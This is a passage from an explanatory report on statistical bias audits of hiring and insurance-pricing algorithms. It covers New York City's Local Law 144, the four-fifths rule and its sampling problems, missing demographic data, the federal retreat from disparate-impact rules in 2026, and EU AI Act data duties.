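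If a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers set their own cut-offs, which are rarely at the median. Suppose the scores of two equal-sized groups are normally distributed with the same mean but standard deviations of 10 and 15 points. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. But an employer that interviews the top 10% would interview 14.4% of the group with the wider spread and 5.6% of the other, a ratio of 0.39. An omnibus test is useful here because distance correlation on the scores can detect a difference in spread if the sample is large enough.

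### Small groups and borrowed data

An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still include the number of people in that category, their selection or scoring rate, and the reason for the omission. Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors often left out the ratios for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants and for American Indian or Alaska Native applicants.

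A group's share of the file is a poor guide to whether its ratio is reliable, and a minimum number of people would work better. In a file of 100,000 people, a 2% minority has 2,000 members, enough to detect a gap of about 3 percentage points. In one of the city's worked examples, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander applicants make up almost 5% of the file, so the auditor can't leave them out, even though there are only 8 of them.

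Sampling error comes up in one other part of the rule. An employer with too few past decisions for a "statistically significant bias audit" may use test data, meaning data that do not come from real use of the tool. The rule does not define the quoted phrase, and its meaning is unclear because significance is a property of a result. A tool with equal selection rates would rarely produce a significant result, however large the file. The city presumably means that the file should be large enough, but it specifies neither a number of records nor a gap that the audit must be able to detect.

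Employers can also rely on pooled data from several users of the same tool. This increases the sample size, but the result describes an average across employers. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that had posted the audit.

### The four-fifths guideline

The impact ratio comes from 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection. Under the four-fifths guideline in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. An employer whose selection procedure has an adverse impact has to show that the procedure is valid for the job.

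Under this guideline, a ratio below 0.8 may not be adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, while a ratio above 0.8 may be if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". The section doesn't specify a test or significance level, so an auditor could in principle use HSIC to assess statistical significance, but would need the gap or the ratio itself to assess practical significance.

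The allowance for small numbers can excuse a serious disparity. If an employer selects 7 of 20 minority applicants and 490 of 980 others, the ratio of selection rates is 0.70, but the p-value is about 0.18. When a small sample points to adverse impact, however, the guideline says the agencies may consider results from a longer period or from similar use of the procedure elsewhere. This resembles the "insufficient information" verdict of an equivalence test more than a pass, although the agencies do not have to look further.

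Under the guideline, federal agencies also look at the whole selection process before its parts. Suppose an AI tool passes 60% of men and 40% of women to interview, and the employer then hires 20% of the interviewed men and 30% of the interviewed women. The employer hires 12% of each group overall, so the agencies would not usually examine the tool, but an audit under Local Law 144 would report a ratio of 0.67.

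### Where the ratio and the test disagree

The city's rule contains two worked examples with illustrative numbers, one for a tool that screens résumés and one for a tool that scores "culture fit". The table adds two things the rule does not require, a p-value for each comparison and the smallest gap detectable with 80% power in a file of that size when selection rates are near 50%.

| Comparison | People | Gap in points | Impact ratio | p-value | Detectable gap in points |
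|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés, women and men | 1,181 and 1,390 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 5.5 |
| Résumés, Black and white applicants | 390 and 797 | 8.1 | 0.84 | 0.009 | 8.7 |
| Résumés, Native American and white applicants | 41 and 797 | 7.8 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 22 |
| Culture fit, Black and Hispanic applicants | 32 and 28 | 14.3 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 36 |

In the résumé example, the ratio for Black applicants meets the four-fifths (0.8) threshold, yet a gap this large would arise by chance in fewer than one audit in a hundred. In the culture-fit example, the ratio for Black applicants is below the threshold, but such a gap would arise by chance in more than a quarter of audits. Native American applicants have almost the same ratio as Black applicants in the résumé example, but the data provide very little evidence about them.

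The p-value of 0.009 comes from one of six comparisons with the most selected group. A Bonferroni correction for all six raises it to about 0.052. A chi-squared test of all seven groups gives about 0.13. An auditor who planned the comparison between Black and white applicants would report a disparity, while one who ran only the seven-group test would not.

### The case for a simple ratio

New York City says it made its choice to be consistent with the federal guidelines. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) grants that the rule is intuitive and the arithmetic simple. Employers can calculate a ratio without a statistician, and applicants can understand it. The rule also measures the size of a disparity, so unlike a significance test, it does not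 flag trivial gaps in very large datasets.

The main statistical objection is that a ratio from a small group is mostly noise. Suppose a tool selects people from two groups at the same underlying rate of 50%. If an audit covers 50 people from each group, one group's observed rate will be less than four-fifths of the other's about 27% of the time. With 500 people in each group, this happens in fewer than one audit in a thousand, but if the tool selects only 10% of applicants, it happens in about 23% of audits even with groups of 500. In the résumé example, Native American women are the only combination of sex and race with a ratio below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of the 17, and one more selection would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90.

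A ratio above 0.8 is no more reliable as a sign of fairness. If a system's true ratio is exactly 0.8, the observed ratio will exceed 0.8 in about half of all audits, whatever the sample size. In the running example, where the true ratio is 0.90, the observed ratio would exceed 0.8 about 96% of the time.

The result also depends on whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. Selection rates of 90% and 75% give a ratio of 0.83, which satisfies the rule, but the second group is rejected two and a half times as often as the first. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* finds many ambiguities in the rule's definition and use. For example, 54% of the New York audits reported at least one impact ratio above 1, which is impossible by definition. This generally happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

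None of these objections is a reason to prefer distance correlation or HSIC to the ratio. For yes/no decisions, a confidence interval around the ratio or the gap would address most of them, and it would need only the numbers employers already have to publish.

### What the published audits contain

Of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues found, 53% reported at least one ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios concerned race or combinations of race and sex. An earlier search they cite found that 96% of 386 individual ratios were above 0.8. The two figures are compatible because one audit can contain around twenty ratios, some from very small groups. The 53% therefore reflects both real disparities and chance, and the ratios alone do not show how much is due to each.

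Missing data are a larger problem. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed some people whose sex or race was unknown, and several audits had more such people than people with known categories. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change each ratio. If a group has a applicants, s of whom the tool selected, and x people in the file have no recorded category, the group's true selection rate lies between

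s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

Both limits assume that all the missing people belong to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. The city's résumé example has 250 people without a category. If the white selection rate stayed the same, the ratio for Black applicants, published as 0.84, could be anything from 0.51 to 1.27. Across the real audits that disclosed the number of missing people, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

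These limits are deliberately extreme. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that the missing people were distributed across groups like everyone else, the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 fell to 28%. Neither figure is an estimate of how many tools break the four-fifths rule. A p-value or distance correlation calculated from the remaining records would reflect none of this uncertainty.

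Some audits contained no information about the tool's effects. About 16% of the audit reports used test data, and in one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random. Such scores are independent of race, so they would pass any independence test about 95% of the time. Another set of test data gave every group the same selection rate.

Although the law has no pass mark, some companies have claimed a pass. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had recorded a failure. Nothing in these verdicts limits the chance that a tool with a large disparity will pass.

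New York City has done little to catch poor audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, which called enforcement "ineffective". City officials had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Of the staff's test calls to the city's complaint line, 75% never reached the right department. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

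Better enforcement would make the audits more complete but would not make their results more certain. An audit can meet every requirement of the rule and still be too small to detect a 20-point gap for some groups.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal support for the four-fifths guideline weakened sharply in 2026. The guideline is part of disparate-impact law, under which a practice can be unlawful for its unequal effects even if nobody intended them. The Justice Department's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025) had already cut back the department's rules on discrimination in federally funded programmes.

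In June 2026, the Justice Department announced its conclusion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines violate the Constitution by pressing employers to discriminate by race. In the opinion, the department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) also argues that plaintiffs must show that the employer's practice itself caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices. Plaintiffs would then have to identify an alternative that causes less disparity and serves the employer equally well.

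If courts adopt this view, an unconditional independence test will be weaker evidence. Plaintiffs would need to control for applicants' qualifications and separate the tool's effect from the rest of the hiring process, which brings in the difficulties of conditional testing.

Other agencies have acted on the opinion or on related orders. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The Labor Department's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* withdrew its rules for federal contractors, effective 26 October 2026. Those rules included a copy of the four-fifths guideline, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013).

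The EEOC intends to rescind its own version. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists the agency's projected dates as November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for the change to take effect. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the proposal to the White House for review. Title VII, the employment discrimination statute, would remain in force. According to National Law Review, private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims, and courts might continue to find the old guidelines persuasive.

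Local Law 144 takes its categories from the EEO-1, an annual report on the make-up of an employer's workforce, though it does not depend on the federal guidelines. In July 2026 the EEOC proposed to abolish that report, which ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) describes as a 60-year-old requirement. The proposal would also end the duty to keep the related records, according to CUPA-HR (2026), an association of human resources staff in higher education. If it takes effect, New York City may have to write its own list of categories, and auditors may find it harder to get data on race and sex.

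### Insurance pricing in Colorado and New York State

Insurance regulators assess fairness differently from hiring regulators because they accept that people with different risks may pay different prices. According to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Colorado and New York State require companies to show that their pricing systems do not discriminate. The test statistics the two states have proposed correspond to conditional demographic parity and to a test for proxy discrimination, although neither state uses those names.

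The standard audit uses a regression like the one for the Illinois insurers. The auditor checks whether the coefficient on the protected attribute differs significantly from zero or falls within a tolerance band. An ordinary HSIC test of price against race would also pick up differences that the risk factors explain, so it would not answer the auditor's question. A conditional HSIC test would, but it would not give a difference in dollars to compare with the tolerance.

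Passing an insurer because a coefficient is not significant has the same weakness as any other significance rule, and the usual standard errors can also be wrong. Their formula assumes that prices vary randomly around the regression line, but a pricing algorithm always returns the same price for the same customer. Prices depart from the line because the algorithm is more complicated than the auditor's regression. In the Illinois data, correcting for this raised some standard errors and lowered others, by a factor of up to 2.6. An uncorrected audit could therefore pass one insurer and fail another because of the formula.

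### Duties without a metric in the EU

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring, to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Providers must also take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The duties were originally set to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

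Article 10 does not specify a ratio, significance level or tolerance. A provider could use distance correlation or HSIC to look for links between a protected attribute and the outcomes in its training data. A non-significant result would not by itself show that the provider had met its duty, and a system can make biased decisions even if the test detects no link in its training data.

A provider needs people's protected attributes to run any such test, but EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. The Act as adopted makes an exception when using these data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. The provider must limit access to the data, delete them after correcting the bias and not pass them to anyone else. An outside auditor may therefore have to send the provider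 a test to run instead of asking for the data, and could then do little to check whether the provider had left out any records.
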